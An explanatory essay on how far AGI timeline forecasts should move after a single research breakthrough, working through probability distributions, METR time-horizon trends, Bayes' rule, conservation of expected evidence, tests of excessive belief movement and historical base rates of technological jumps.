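# How much a single research breakthrough should shorten forecasts of general AI

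## What is being forecast, and what counts as a breakthrough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. Researchers, AI companies and forecasting groups publish estimates of when it will arrive and revise them as evidence comes in. Much of the evidence accumulates slowly, as test scores rise and computing power grows, but some comes all at once, when a laboratory announces a new training method or shows a system doing something no machine had done before. Forecasters then have to decide whether to move their dates, and how far.

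A short exchange in July 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum read by many AI forecasters, covers most of what people disagree about. One participant shared notes from an interview with OpenAI's researchers about the model behind their mathematics-olympiad result. According to the notes, the techniques were general and helped especially with training on problems whose solutions are hard to check. A second participant found this "markedly timeline-shortening", provided the researchers were telling the truth.

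The reply's writer doubted that anyone at OpenAI was lying, but saw little reason to change forecasts. The writer argued that people who expected AGI in 2027 or 2028 had already assumed research would succeed along the way, so one success could not bring their dates forward by much. AGI also needed further advances, since language models still could not manage the growing context in a long piece of work. And such advances keep happening. OpenAI's previous one, the model o1, had come from getting reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) to work on language models.

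The size of the update should depend on whether those claims hold. A forecaster needs to know how much successful research they had already assumed when setting the old date, how many pieces are still missing, how often advances arrive anyway and, as the second participant's proviso suggests, whether the announcement is true. They also need a clear forecast to update, and many forecasts are less clear than they look.

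### Dates and distributions

A forecaster's "timeline" is a probability distribution over the dates on which AI might reach a stated milestone. People quote the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, but it doesn't show how widely the distribution is spread. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published new estimates for a milestone in automated programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Brendan Halstead, a member of the group, gave the milestone a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. His median therefore fell before January 2030, but he still thought there was a one in five chance that the milestone would not arrive by January 2035.

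The same news can also change the median and the chance of arrival by a given year by quite different amounts. Suppose a forecaster has a median of 2035 and gives a 5 per cent chance of arrival before 2029. After an announcement, she doubles that chance to 10 per cent and reduces the probability on all later dates in proportion. If she had about six percentage points on each year around 2035, her median moves earlier by less than six months. Someone preparing for an early arrival would consider this a large update, but someone who follows only her median would hardly notice it.

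Confusing the two figures leads to misreadings. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on political questions) gave a median estimate of a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours. This means they thought AGI would probably come after 2048, if at all, not that they expected it in that year.

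Another kind of forecast is the scenario, a dated story of one possible future. The best-known example is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, its dates were earlier than the authors' medians but still close to the years most of them considered most likely. The most likely year comes before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates.

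### The milestones

The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of milestones rather than a single event called AGI, and it defines several of them by what a company would choose to do. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. A milestone beyond that is top-expert-dominating AI, which outdoes top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

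Other forecasters focus on the full automation of AI research, meaning AI that can advance the research without human help at least as fast as people did. They watch this milestone because it might speed up everything after it. It is not AGI by most definitions, since a system could be excellent at running machine-learning experiments but poor at much other work.

The choice of milestone changes the forecast date even when the forecaster's evidence and general view of AI progress stay the same. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger version of the automated coder, was 2030. He added a year to get 2031 for AGI, and a headline writer could have used either date.

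A forecast also needs to specify which event it is dating. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi distinguishes the time until some AI system has a capability, the time until that capability changes anything in the physical world, and the time until human decisions no longer affect the outcome. A laboratory could reach the capability well before anyone outside noticed.

Some forecasts don't define general AI. The 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with only "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay whose title asks whether anyone will be able to score the prediction, points out that the report scores its own predictions every year but gives no criterion for scoring this one. The forecast is just as hard to update, because without a milestone nobody can say whether a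 new result in mathematics brings it closer to coming true.

### Time horizon and doubling time

Many forecasts start from a measured trend, and the one forecasters cite most often comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to finish tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

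The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. Wiblin's July 2026 podcast episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives a doubling time of about seven months up to the middle of 2024 and about four months since. The horizon grows eightfold in a year at the faster rate, compared with a little over threefold at the slower one. A model with a 16-hour horizon needs about 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours, which would take around 14 months at the faster rate and around 24 at the slower one.

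METR's measure is narrower than its fame suggests, and Wiblin gives several reasons to interpret it with care. The tasks are cleanly specified and come from the fields where AI does best. The people METR times are new to the code they work on, and a colleague who knew it well might in some cases need only a tenth of the time. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50 per cent success rate always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. The task length that models can handle also falls sharply when they must be more reliable. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, the best models had passed 16 hours at 50 per cent reliability by September but managed only about three hours at 80 per cent. By then they had also exceeded the top of METR's scale, so nobody can infer the current trend from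 it with much confidence.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the whole exercise. He uses figures released by OpenAI and Google on their internal AI use to argue that real research is far messier than the test tasks. He finds that the horizon at 80 per cent success on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. A few months at one company is weak evidence for a long-run rate, but it does concern the work that would have to be automated, which METR's tasks only approximate.

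To forecast a date from a trend, we also need to know what level the trend must reach. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) illustrates this with revenue. A leading AI company then had revenue of around $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, but the group could not say what revenue would amount to AGI. Time horizon, which measures task length, has the same problem. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that they did not know what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon would.

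They now prefer a measure with a clearer end point, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers inside AI companies. Kokotajlo put that factor at 2 and guessed that it would be about 20 when the automated coder arrived. The group extrapolates the part above 1, because a factor of 1 means AI gives no help. For Kokotajlo that part has to grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings, which takes about 21 months at his estimate of five months per doubling. This gives a date in the spring of 2028, based on a starting factor, a final factor and a doubling time that are all judgements.

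### Methods, results and products

A research advance is a new method or idea that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, and a large one is usually called a "breakthrough". Journalists use that word much more loosely, for at least three kinds of events that affect a forecast in different ways.

Reasoning models are the clearest recent case of a new method. Laboratories used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before answering, rewarding them for correct answers. Earlier attempts had failed because individual steps were too unreliable for a long chain of reasoning to succeed. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-4 scored slightly better than guessing in 2023 on a set of science questions written for people with doctorates, and o1 reached 70 per cent in the autumn of 2024. Other laboratories could also use the method and apply it to many other kinds of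 problem.

A new result shows that a system can do something impressive, but the public may learn little about how. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a well-known puzzle in geometry. Mathematicians were impressed, and Wiblin thought it very cool, but he did not change his forecast. This was partly because he already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics, and partly because OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried, or how much computing power it had used, to get this one success. He would have reacted more strongly to signs of sudden original insight in the model's reasoning, since nobody trains for that directly and it might carry over to other fields.

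A new product can matter to a forecast even if it involves no new idea. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 convinced many programmers that they could hand whole projects to an AI agent. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called such agents "slop" that October, but by December he was writing that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin knew of no progress on the obstacles sceptics had pointed to, such as learning from experience after release, and his best explanation was more data, computing power and reinforcement learning. But useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he expected, and he counted that as a reason to shorten his timeline.

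The size of an update therefore depends on how far the event differs from what the forecaster expected, not simply on how much new science is in the news. This made the olympiad announcement awkward, because it combined a result that outsiders could see with claims about a method that they could not.

A trend-breaking advance is one large enough to lift progress clearly above its previous trend, and many real advances do not qualify. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, was about ten times as efficient as GPT-4, but it came out about two years later, and 80,000 Hours notes that this was roughly the existing rate of improvement. Western AI stocks still fell because V3 was seen as a revolution in efficiency. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that most of the futures in which AI research is fully automated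 before 2028 now seemed to him to involve a fairly large trend-breaking breakthrough. On that view, an advance of ordinary size does little to make such early dates more likely.

### Where forecasts stood in November 2026

Published forecasts in November 2026 ranged from the following year to the middle of the century. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent, both assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Zvi put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. 80,000 Hours gave a better than even chance that a system would do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans by 2035. On 26 July, the question list on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, showed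 October 2032 for the "first general AI system", under a definition that 80,000 Hours criticise for requiring robotic skills while leaving out long independent work and new scientific insight. The latest date came from the expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In April and May, its members forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, in what year. Lee gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that beats a top-tenth professional at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. The median expert put the chance of agreement at 80 per cent and the median year, if it happens, at 2050.

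That last condition is easy to overlook. If one person held both of the panel's median beliefs, they would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, and their unconditional median would be later than 2050. Definitions and conditions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but Lifland put only one year between one milestone and the next, and it would take many steps of that size to cover two decades. Most of the remaining gap is probably real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

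The early dates had moved only days before, and no new method had prompted the move. After four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR published an estimate on 5 November that the company was making AI progress roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI then released fuller data on its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure.

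## The probability rules that limit an update

A forecaster can use probability theory to check whether her reactions to different pieces of news are consistent with one another, though not to work out when AGI will arrive. If she moves her dates earlier after every announcement and never moves them later, she has probably made a mistake, whatever turns out to be true about AI.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

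Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a 20 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, a forecaster updates her odds on news by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the news is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 20 per cent, and a laboratory then announces a model that keeps learning after release. She thinks the announcement is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2030 as if it won't. She multiplies her odds by this likelihood ratio of 3, which raises them from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43 per cent. If she thought the announcement equally likely in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and she should not change her forecast, however impressive the model. Laboratories would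 probably keep announcing impressive results even if AGI were thirty years away, so for many announcements the ratio can't be far above 1.

The same ratio also changes people's forecasts by different amounts, depending on where they start. A ratio of 3 raises a forecast of 2 per cent to just under 6 per cent, and one of 43 per cent to 69 per cent. Two people could therefore agree completely about what the news means and still report very different updates.

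Likelihood ratios are hard to guess directly, because few people can judge how often a given announcement would come in a world without AGI by 2030. Giving two forecasts, one if an advance comes and one if it does not, and working out the rest from those is usually easier.

### An unexpected breakthrough and an expected one

Take a forecaster who gives a certain breakthrough an 8 per cent chance of arriving this year, a figure that should rest on how often such advances have come before. If it arrives, she will put AGI by 2030 at 70 per cent. If it does not, she will put it at 25 per cent. Her forecast today has to be the average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is:

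0.08 × 70% + 0.92 × 25% = 28.6%

Her forecast rises by 41.4 points if the breakthrough comes and falls by 3.6 points if the year ends without it. The rise is 11.5 times as large as the fall, but the fall is 11.5 times as likely, so her average change is zero.

This balance holds for any numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the essay that gave the rule its name, derives it in a few lines. A hypothesis H can be true together with the evidence E or without it, so the probability of H is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. Writing each case out in full gives

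P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is what the forecaster believes now, and the right side is the average of what she might believe after seeing the evidence. If the two sides differ, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women and described the witch trials in 1631. The court took a prisoner's fear as proof of guilt, but it also took calm as proof, since witches were supposed to feign innocence. If both were evidence of guilt, the court should have raised its estimate before looking at her. An AI forecaster makes the same mistake if she treats a startling new model as a sign that AGI is near, and treats a disappointing one as the same sign on the theory that the laboratories are hiding something better.

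If the forecaster instead gives the same breakthrough a 60 per cent chance and keeps her other two numbers, her current forecast becomes 52 per cent. Learning that the breakthrough had happened would raise it by only 18 points, and learning that it hadn't would lower it by 27. The table shows two more cases.

| Chance of the breakthrough this year | Forecast today | Change if it comes | Change if it does not |
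|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 28.6% | +41.4 points | −3.6 points |
| 30% | 38.5% | +31.5 points | −13.5 points |
| 60% | 52% | +18 points | −27 points |
| 90% | 65.5% | +4.5 points | −40.5 points |

In every row, the sizes of the two changes add up to 45 points, the difference between 70 and 25. The more likely she thought the breakthrough was, the closer her forecast already was to 70 before it came. The likelihood ratio of the news is about 5.8 in the top row but only 2.2 in the 60 per cent row, because a breakthrough that was likely anyway would also happen in many of the cases where AGI does not arrive by 2030.

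The arithmetic partly supports the sceptical reply in the LessWrong exchange of July 2025. Forecasters who already expected research to succeed belong near the bottom of the table, where success adds little. But the participant who wanted to shorten timelines might have started near the top, where it adds more. The two could have disagreed only about how likely OpenAI's achievements had seemed beforehand.

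Forecasters tend to neglect the last column. Someone who would shorten her timeline on good news must lengthen it when the news fails to come, and if she thought the news more likely than not, she must lengthen it by more than she would have shortened it. Laboratories don't issue press releases when they fail to solve a problem such as continual learning in a given year. A forecaster who reacts only to announcements will therefore shorten her timeline after successes without lengthening it after failures, and her dates will move earlier without justification. Yudkowsky points out that scientists write down their predictions in advance to avoid this sort of mistake. A forecaster can do the same by noting in January which advances she expects by December.

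One way the table simplifies real forecasting is by holding the forecast after a quiet year at 25 per cent. Someone who thought a breakthrough 60 per cent likely this year would probably think it fairly likely next year too, so her forecast after a quiet year would be above 25 per cent. The gap between her two possible forecasts would be narrower, and both changes would be smaller.

Predicting accurately how one would react to the news is harder than the arithmetic. Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) deals with the chance of an AI catastrophe rather than with dates, but the same probability rules apply. He imagines someone who is 80 per cent sure that a future model will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent after meeting such a model and at 10 per cent otherwise, so the right figure today is 42 per cent. But the model is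 still an abstraction, and the person guesses that meeting it would lead to an estimate of only 20 per cent, which gives 18 per cent overall. When the model arrives as predicted, the estimate jumps from 18 to 50 per cent, even though the person had largely expected this.

Carlsmith thinks he once did something similar. He had published a 5 per cent estimate of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 per cent estimate that the relevant systems would exist by then. Together, those figures implied that he would put the risk at only 8 per cent once he saw such systems, but he realised that he would be much more worried than that.

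The more likely the breakthrough is, the more this error distorts a forecast of dates. Suppose our forecaster writes down 30 per cent for the case where the breakthrough comes, but would say 70 per cent on the day. Her forecast today is about 3 points too low if the breakthrough has an 8 per cent chance, and 24 points too low if it has a 60 per cent chance. But the 70 may itself be the mistake. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a fear of flying, who knows that a crash will seem more likely once he is on the plane but should not raise his estimate now because of that.

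### Why the usual year can lengthen a forecast

In the 8 per cent case, the forecaster knows she has a 92 per cent chance of lowering her forecast by the end of the year. She doesn't have to lower it now, because the rule restricts the average change and not its direction. Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) lists as its first error the idea that someone who can predict the direction of an update should make it immediately. In Carlsmith's example, a person who is 99 per cent sure who won an election is about to open the newspaper. She can be 99 per cent sure that her confidence will rise, but only by one point, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it will fall by 99 points.

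Questions about whether something will happen by a certain date often follow this pattern, because each uneventful year leaves less time for it to happen. If the breakthrough has an 8 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of four years in a row without it is about 72 per cent. So even a forecaster whose numbers were exactly right would most likely lengthen her timeline four times in a row, which would make her look as if she had been too optimistic all along.

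In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt described how he would update his forecasts under several scenarios for the following year. In the middle scenario, AI would speed up research engineers at AI companies by about 1.75 times and typically complete tasks of nearly a day. He expected that he would then move his dates slightly later and noticeably lower his probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2029. He explained in a footnote that this was consistent with conservation of expected evidence, because there was also some chance that he would update a lot towards much earlier dates.

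He also described what could cause the large update. If by June 2026 AI was speeding up research engineers about threefold and usually finishing tasks that take people several weeks, he would raise his chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 from around 6 per cent to perhaps 15. "Powerful AI" is Anthropic's term for systems that match or exceed Nobel prizewinners across most disciplines. Describing these conditions makes the footnote's defence more credible, because a forecaster who justifies a series of small lengthenings by the small chance of a large shortening should be able to say what would cause the shortening.

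Conservation also limits how likely a large rise can be. As Carlsmith puts it, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability for something will ever grow x-fold. If someone at 10 per cent thought it more likely than not that she would later reach 20, the average of her expected future probabilities would be above 10, even if she expected to fall to zero otherwise. Greenblatt's move from 6 to 15 per cent is a two-and-a-half-fold increase, so at 6 per cent he could have given himself at most a 40 per cent chance of ever reaching 15. If a sceptic puts AGI by 2030 at 1 per cent but sees more than a 10 per cent chance that next year's models will take her to 10, her 1 per cent is too low.

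A forecaster can also expect to update towards something he still considers unlikely. Carlsmith takes an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a passenger is on a boat going down a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10 per cent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill him, so he puts his chance of dying at 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so a mile downstream. He should therefore expect, with 80 per cent probability, to see no sign there and raise his estimate of his chance of dying to 10 per cent, even though he still expects to live.

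A forecast of AGI can work in the same way. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI by 2030 needs two advances. She gives the first an 80 per cent chance of arriving this year and, if it does, gives the second a 30 per cent chance of following in time. If the first does not arrive this year, she will rule out AGI by 2030. Her forecast is therefore 24 per cent, and she will probably raise it to 30 per cent by December. Because she already expected the first advance, its arrival raises her forecast by only six points, and she would be overreacting if she then thought AGI by 2030 more likely than not.

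### How much movement is too much

Outsiders rarely know what a forecaster expected to see, so they can't check her updates one by one, but they may be able to see how often and how far her forecast moves. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned conservation of expected evidence into a test of these movements. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and summing the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1−p), which is largest at 50 per cent and zero when the answer is known. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the question eventually resolves, uncertainty ends at zero, so the expected sum of squared changes is p(1−p) for the starting probability p.

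The proof takes two steps. If a belief moves from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p−1)(p−q). By conservation of expected evidence, the average value of q is p, so the expression averages to zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin, watched by someone who wants to know whether both will land heads. Her belief starts at 25 per cent. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero, for a total movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50 per cent and then moves to zero or 100 per cent, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

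For a forecast of AGI by 2030 that starts at 30 per cent, the expected sum of squared changes is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, including the final jump when everyone learns the answer. A ten-point move contributes 0.1 squared, or 0.01, so the total is equivalent to 21 such moves. Because changes are squared, large ones add disproportionately more than small ones. In the 8 per cent example, the quiet year contributes about 0.001 and the breakthrough contributes 0.17, while the average for that forecast's whole life is 0.20. The jump isn't necessarily a mistake, since 0.20 is an average over possible futures and most of them contain no such jump, but she can't expect to have many years like that.

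The test has little power against a single forecaster, because the average does not show how far one record may stray from it. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a forecast that starts at 30 per cent would need total movement of about 2.5, or nearly 250 ten-point moves, before an observer could reject correct updating with 95 per cent confidence. They believe the true threshold is lower. For a forecast that starts at 50 per cent, the formula gives 2.69, but their numerical work suggests a figure closer to 1.31. Even that is 131 ten-point moves on one question, more than almost anyone would publish.

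A single record of forecasts can't reveal whether a forecaster updates too little. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe on some day before the election. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, and if he wins, the observer's belief will have climbed to certainty in tiny steps whose squares add up to almost zero. Similarly, a forecaster who slightly lowers her probability of AGI by 2030 every quiet year could be correctly waiting for a rare jump or ignoring the news, and her record would look the same in both cases.

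A forecaster can also pass the test with a bad model of the world, as long as she updates consistently within it. She can pass even if she misses a piece of evidence entirely, because her beliefs still look like those of someone who updated correctly on less information.

Pooling many questions makes the test much stronger. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is a total movement of at least 3, which takes about 15 resolved questions that each start at 30 per cent. The questions also need to be independent. One person's forecasts of AGI by 2028, 2030 and 2035 would mostly respond to the same events, so they are closer to one record than three.

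The test also needs a probability, but many AI forecasters publish dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that movement in a series of expected values, however large, proves nothing unless one knows how uncertain the forecaster was at the start. If her distribution for the arrival of AGI had a standard deviation of ten years, the expected sum of squared changes in her average date would be 100, equivalent to 25 moves of two years each. A forecaster with a wide distribution can therefore shift her average date by two years many times without doing anything wrong. Forecasters usually quote medians rather than averages. The exact result doesn't apply to medians, but a shift in a median is just as hard to judge without knowing the spread.

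Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, and those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. On Betfair, a large betting exchange, price movements roughly matched the fall in uncertainty once the researchers had removed very rapid fluctuations.

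One possible cause is base-rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to what one believed before. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) model this habit in *Base-Rate Neglect* and find that a person's beliefs come to reflect the most recent signals instead of settling down as evidence accumulates. However, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence but underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. None of this work is about AI, but if AI forecasters behave like everyone else, they will overreact to the weekly run of product launches and benchmark scores and underreact to the rare advance that should change their minds.

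### Learning from dramatic events

The best-known argument for barely changing a forecast after a dramatic event is *Against Learning from Dramatic Events* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander. He argues that a sensible person should estimate in advance how often such events happen and change that estimate only slightly when one occurs. Before 11 September 2001, he thinks, analysts could have used the record of terrorist attacks to predict an enormous one every fifty years or so, and chosen a level of precaution to match. When the attack came, they should have checked their calculation and carried on, but the American government treated it as proof that the world had changed.

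Alexander's numerical example is whether COVID escaped from a laboratory. He imagines someone who gives equal weight to two theories, one putting the chance of a laboratory-leak pandemic in any decade at 33 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. This person's overall estimate is about 21 per cent. Learning that COVID was a leak would make the higher-risk theory about three times as likely as the other, but would raise the estimate only to 27.5 per cent. Learning that it was not a leak would lower the estimate to about 20 per cent. Alexander concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5 per cent should probably want to ban it at 20 per cent.

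He also gives an example of people learning too much from one event. After Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed, critics told effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation) to denounce deceptive executives early and insist on strong boards. A year later, OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive and failed, and people drew almost exactly the opposite lessons. Anyone who fully accepted both sets of lessons would have gone from one mistake to the other. AI forecasters run a similar risk when an impressive release and a disappointing one arrive a few months apart.

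But the analogy with pandemics and terrorist attacks is weakened by the fact that laboratories keep a breakthrough and build on it. Leaks and breakthroughs are both evidence of how often such events happen, but a leak leaves the chance of another much as it was. If AGI needs three more advances and one arrives, it now needs two. A forecaster who expected an advance at about that time still shouldn't move much, but to decide how far, she has to consider what the new method makes possible as well as the rate of breakthroughs.

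Alexander accepts several exceptions. An event can expose a flaw in the model that produced the forecast, and some events seem so unlikely beforehand that a single instance should change one's beliefs a great deal. For example, he says that learning King Charles is secretly a lizard alien should make one more suspicious of Joe Biden.

Bayes' rule explains both exceptions. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent confident in a model of AI progress that gives a certain breakthrough a 1 per cent chance this year, and 10 per cent confident in a rival model that gives it a 20 per cent chance. If the breakthrough comes, her confidence in the rival rises to 69 per cent, and the rival's predictions for later years become much more likely too. If her main model had given the breakthrough a 15 per cent chance, her confidence in the rival would rise only to 13 per cent. So a dramatic event should most change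 the forecasts of people who had nearly ruled it out, because their model was probably wrong.

Some people have no model and have never estimated the probability of continual learning arriving this year, so they can't say whether its arrival is surprising or use the table above. Alexander concedes that a dramatic event can usefully remind people to consider evidence that has built up since they last thought about a subject. Someone who last considered AGI in 2022 might reasonably bring her dates forward by decades on the day of a big announcement, but most of that change would come from evidence from the intervening years, which she could have taken into account the day before.

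## How often large research advances come

The 8 per cent chance that the forecaster gave her breakthrough matches a guess by Daniel Kokotajlo, a real forecaster. In July 2025 Ryan Greenblatt published *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?* on LessWrong. Kokotajlo agreed with him that companies probably could not reach AGI just by moving existing resources into reinforcement learning on programming tasks. But he wanted to leave some room for new breakthroughs, such as online learning (or continual learning) and neuralese, in which a model carries its reasoning forward as internal numerical states instead of readable text. He guessed "maybe like 8%/yr" for a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two, once researchers had scaled it up and tinkered with it.

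Another commenter put the figure much closer to 0.3 per cent a year for 2025 to 2027. This person also expected breakthroughs eventually, and cited them and ever cheaper computing power as a reason for not placing their median forecast in the second half of the century. But neuralese, continual learning or a proper long-term memory would probably require changes to the models' architecture, which the commenter doubted companies could make quickly.

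Greenblatt gave a third figure later that year, in a Redwood Research post on Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. He doubted that a massive breakthrough would make the prediction come true. He wrote that trend-breaking breakthroughs seemed to come "more like every 10 years than every couple of years", at least in the automation of software engineering.

### Three guesses about different events

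A forecaster can compare the figures by converting each into the chance of at least one such advance within three years. A yearly probability p gives 1 − (1 − p)³. An average of one advance every ten years, arriving at random, gives 1 − e^(−3/10).

| What counts as an advance | Whose figure | Rate | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to superhuman coders within a year or two | Kokotajlo | 8% a year | 22% |
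| The same | The reply to Kokotajlo | 0.3% a year | 1% |
| Breaks the trend in software automation | Greenblatt | One in 10 years | 26% |
| The same | The pace Greenblatt rejected | One in 2 years | 78% |

These estimates are all judgements rather than measurements. Kokotajlo qualified his number with a "maybe" and a question mark, and Greenblatt did not list the breakthroughs he had in mind.

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt gave similar figures, but for different events. Greenblatt thought that existing trends would take longer than a year or two to produce superhuman coders, so on his view any advance that met Kokotajlo's description would also have to break the trend. But many trend-breaking advances would not meet that description. If one in three did, Greenblatt's rate would give one such advance every thirty years, or about a 10 per cent chance within three years, which is less than half of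 Kokotajlo's figure.

The gap between 8 and 0.3 per cent may have little to do with how often good ideas come. Suppose two people both think that researchers have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding the right idea for continual learning. One thinks companies would then have an 80 per cent chance of getting it working in time, and the other thinks 3 per cent. Their overall estimates would be 8 and 0.3 per cent. The commenter's reason, that architectures are hard to change, is about this later stage.

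When a breakthrough is defined by its consequences, an estimate of how often one comes also goes out of date. In mid-2025, only a very large advance could have produced superhuman coders by 2027. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's own inputs implied that the automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone, would arrive in spring 2028 if the trend continued. An advance made in August 2026 could therefore be much smaller and still bring superhuman coders within a year or two. So the yearly probability of Kokotajlo's event should have risen, even if researchers were having good ideas no more often than before.

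Base rates can also help check other forecasts by the same person. Roughly eighteen months ahead, Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 per cent, and thought it would probably need a breakthrough that made progress much faster. At one breakthrough every ten years, the chance of one in eighteen months is about 14 per cent. For the 6 per cent to hold, nearly half of those breakthroughs, including any in the last few months, would have to lead to powerful AI before the deadline. That share looks too high, but Greenblatt says his 6 per cent gives some weight to the views of people with very short timelines, and his "probably" leaves room for other routes.

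### Jumps in older technologies

The most systematic attempt to measure how often technology leaps ahead is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it counts as a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record fell well outside any plausible continuation.

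They examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found ten events that had produced a jump both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them all:

- the pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
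- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at more than 90 kelvin

About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. These jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.001 per trend per year, or about one every thousand years in a single trend.

Even the study's rate may be too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts says in its notes on method that the sample is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. Greenblatt's figure of one in ten years is a hundred times the study's rate, so a sceptic might conclude that it is far too high.

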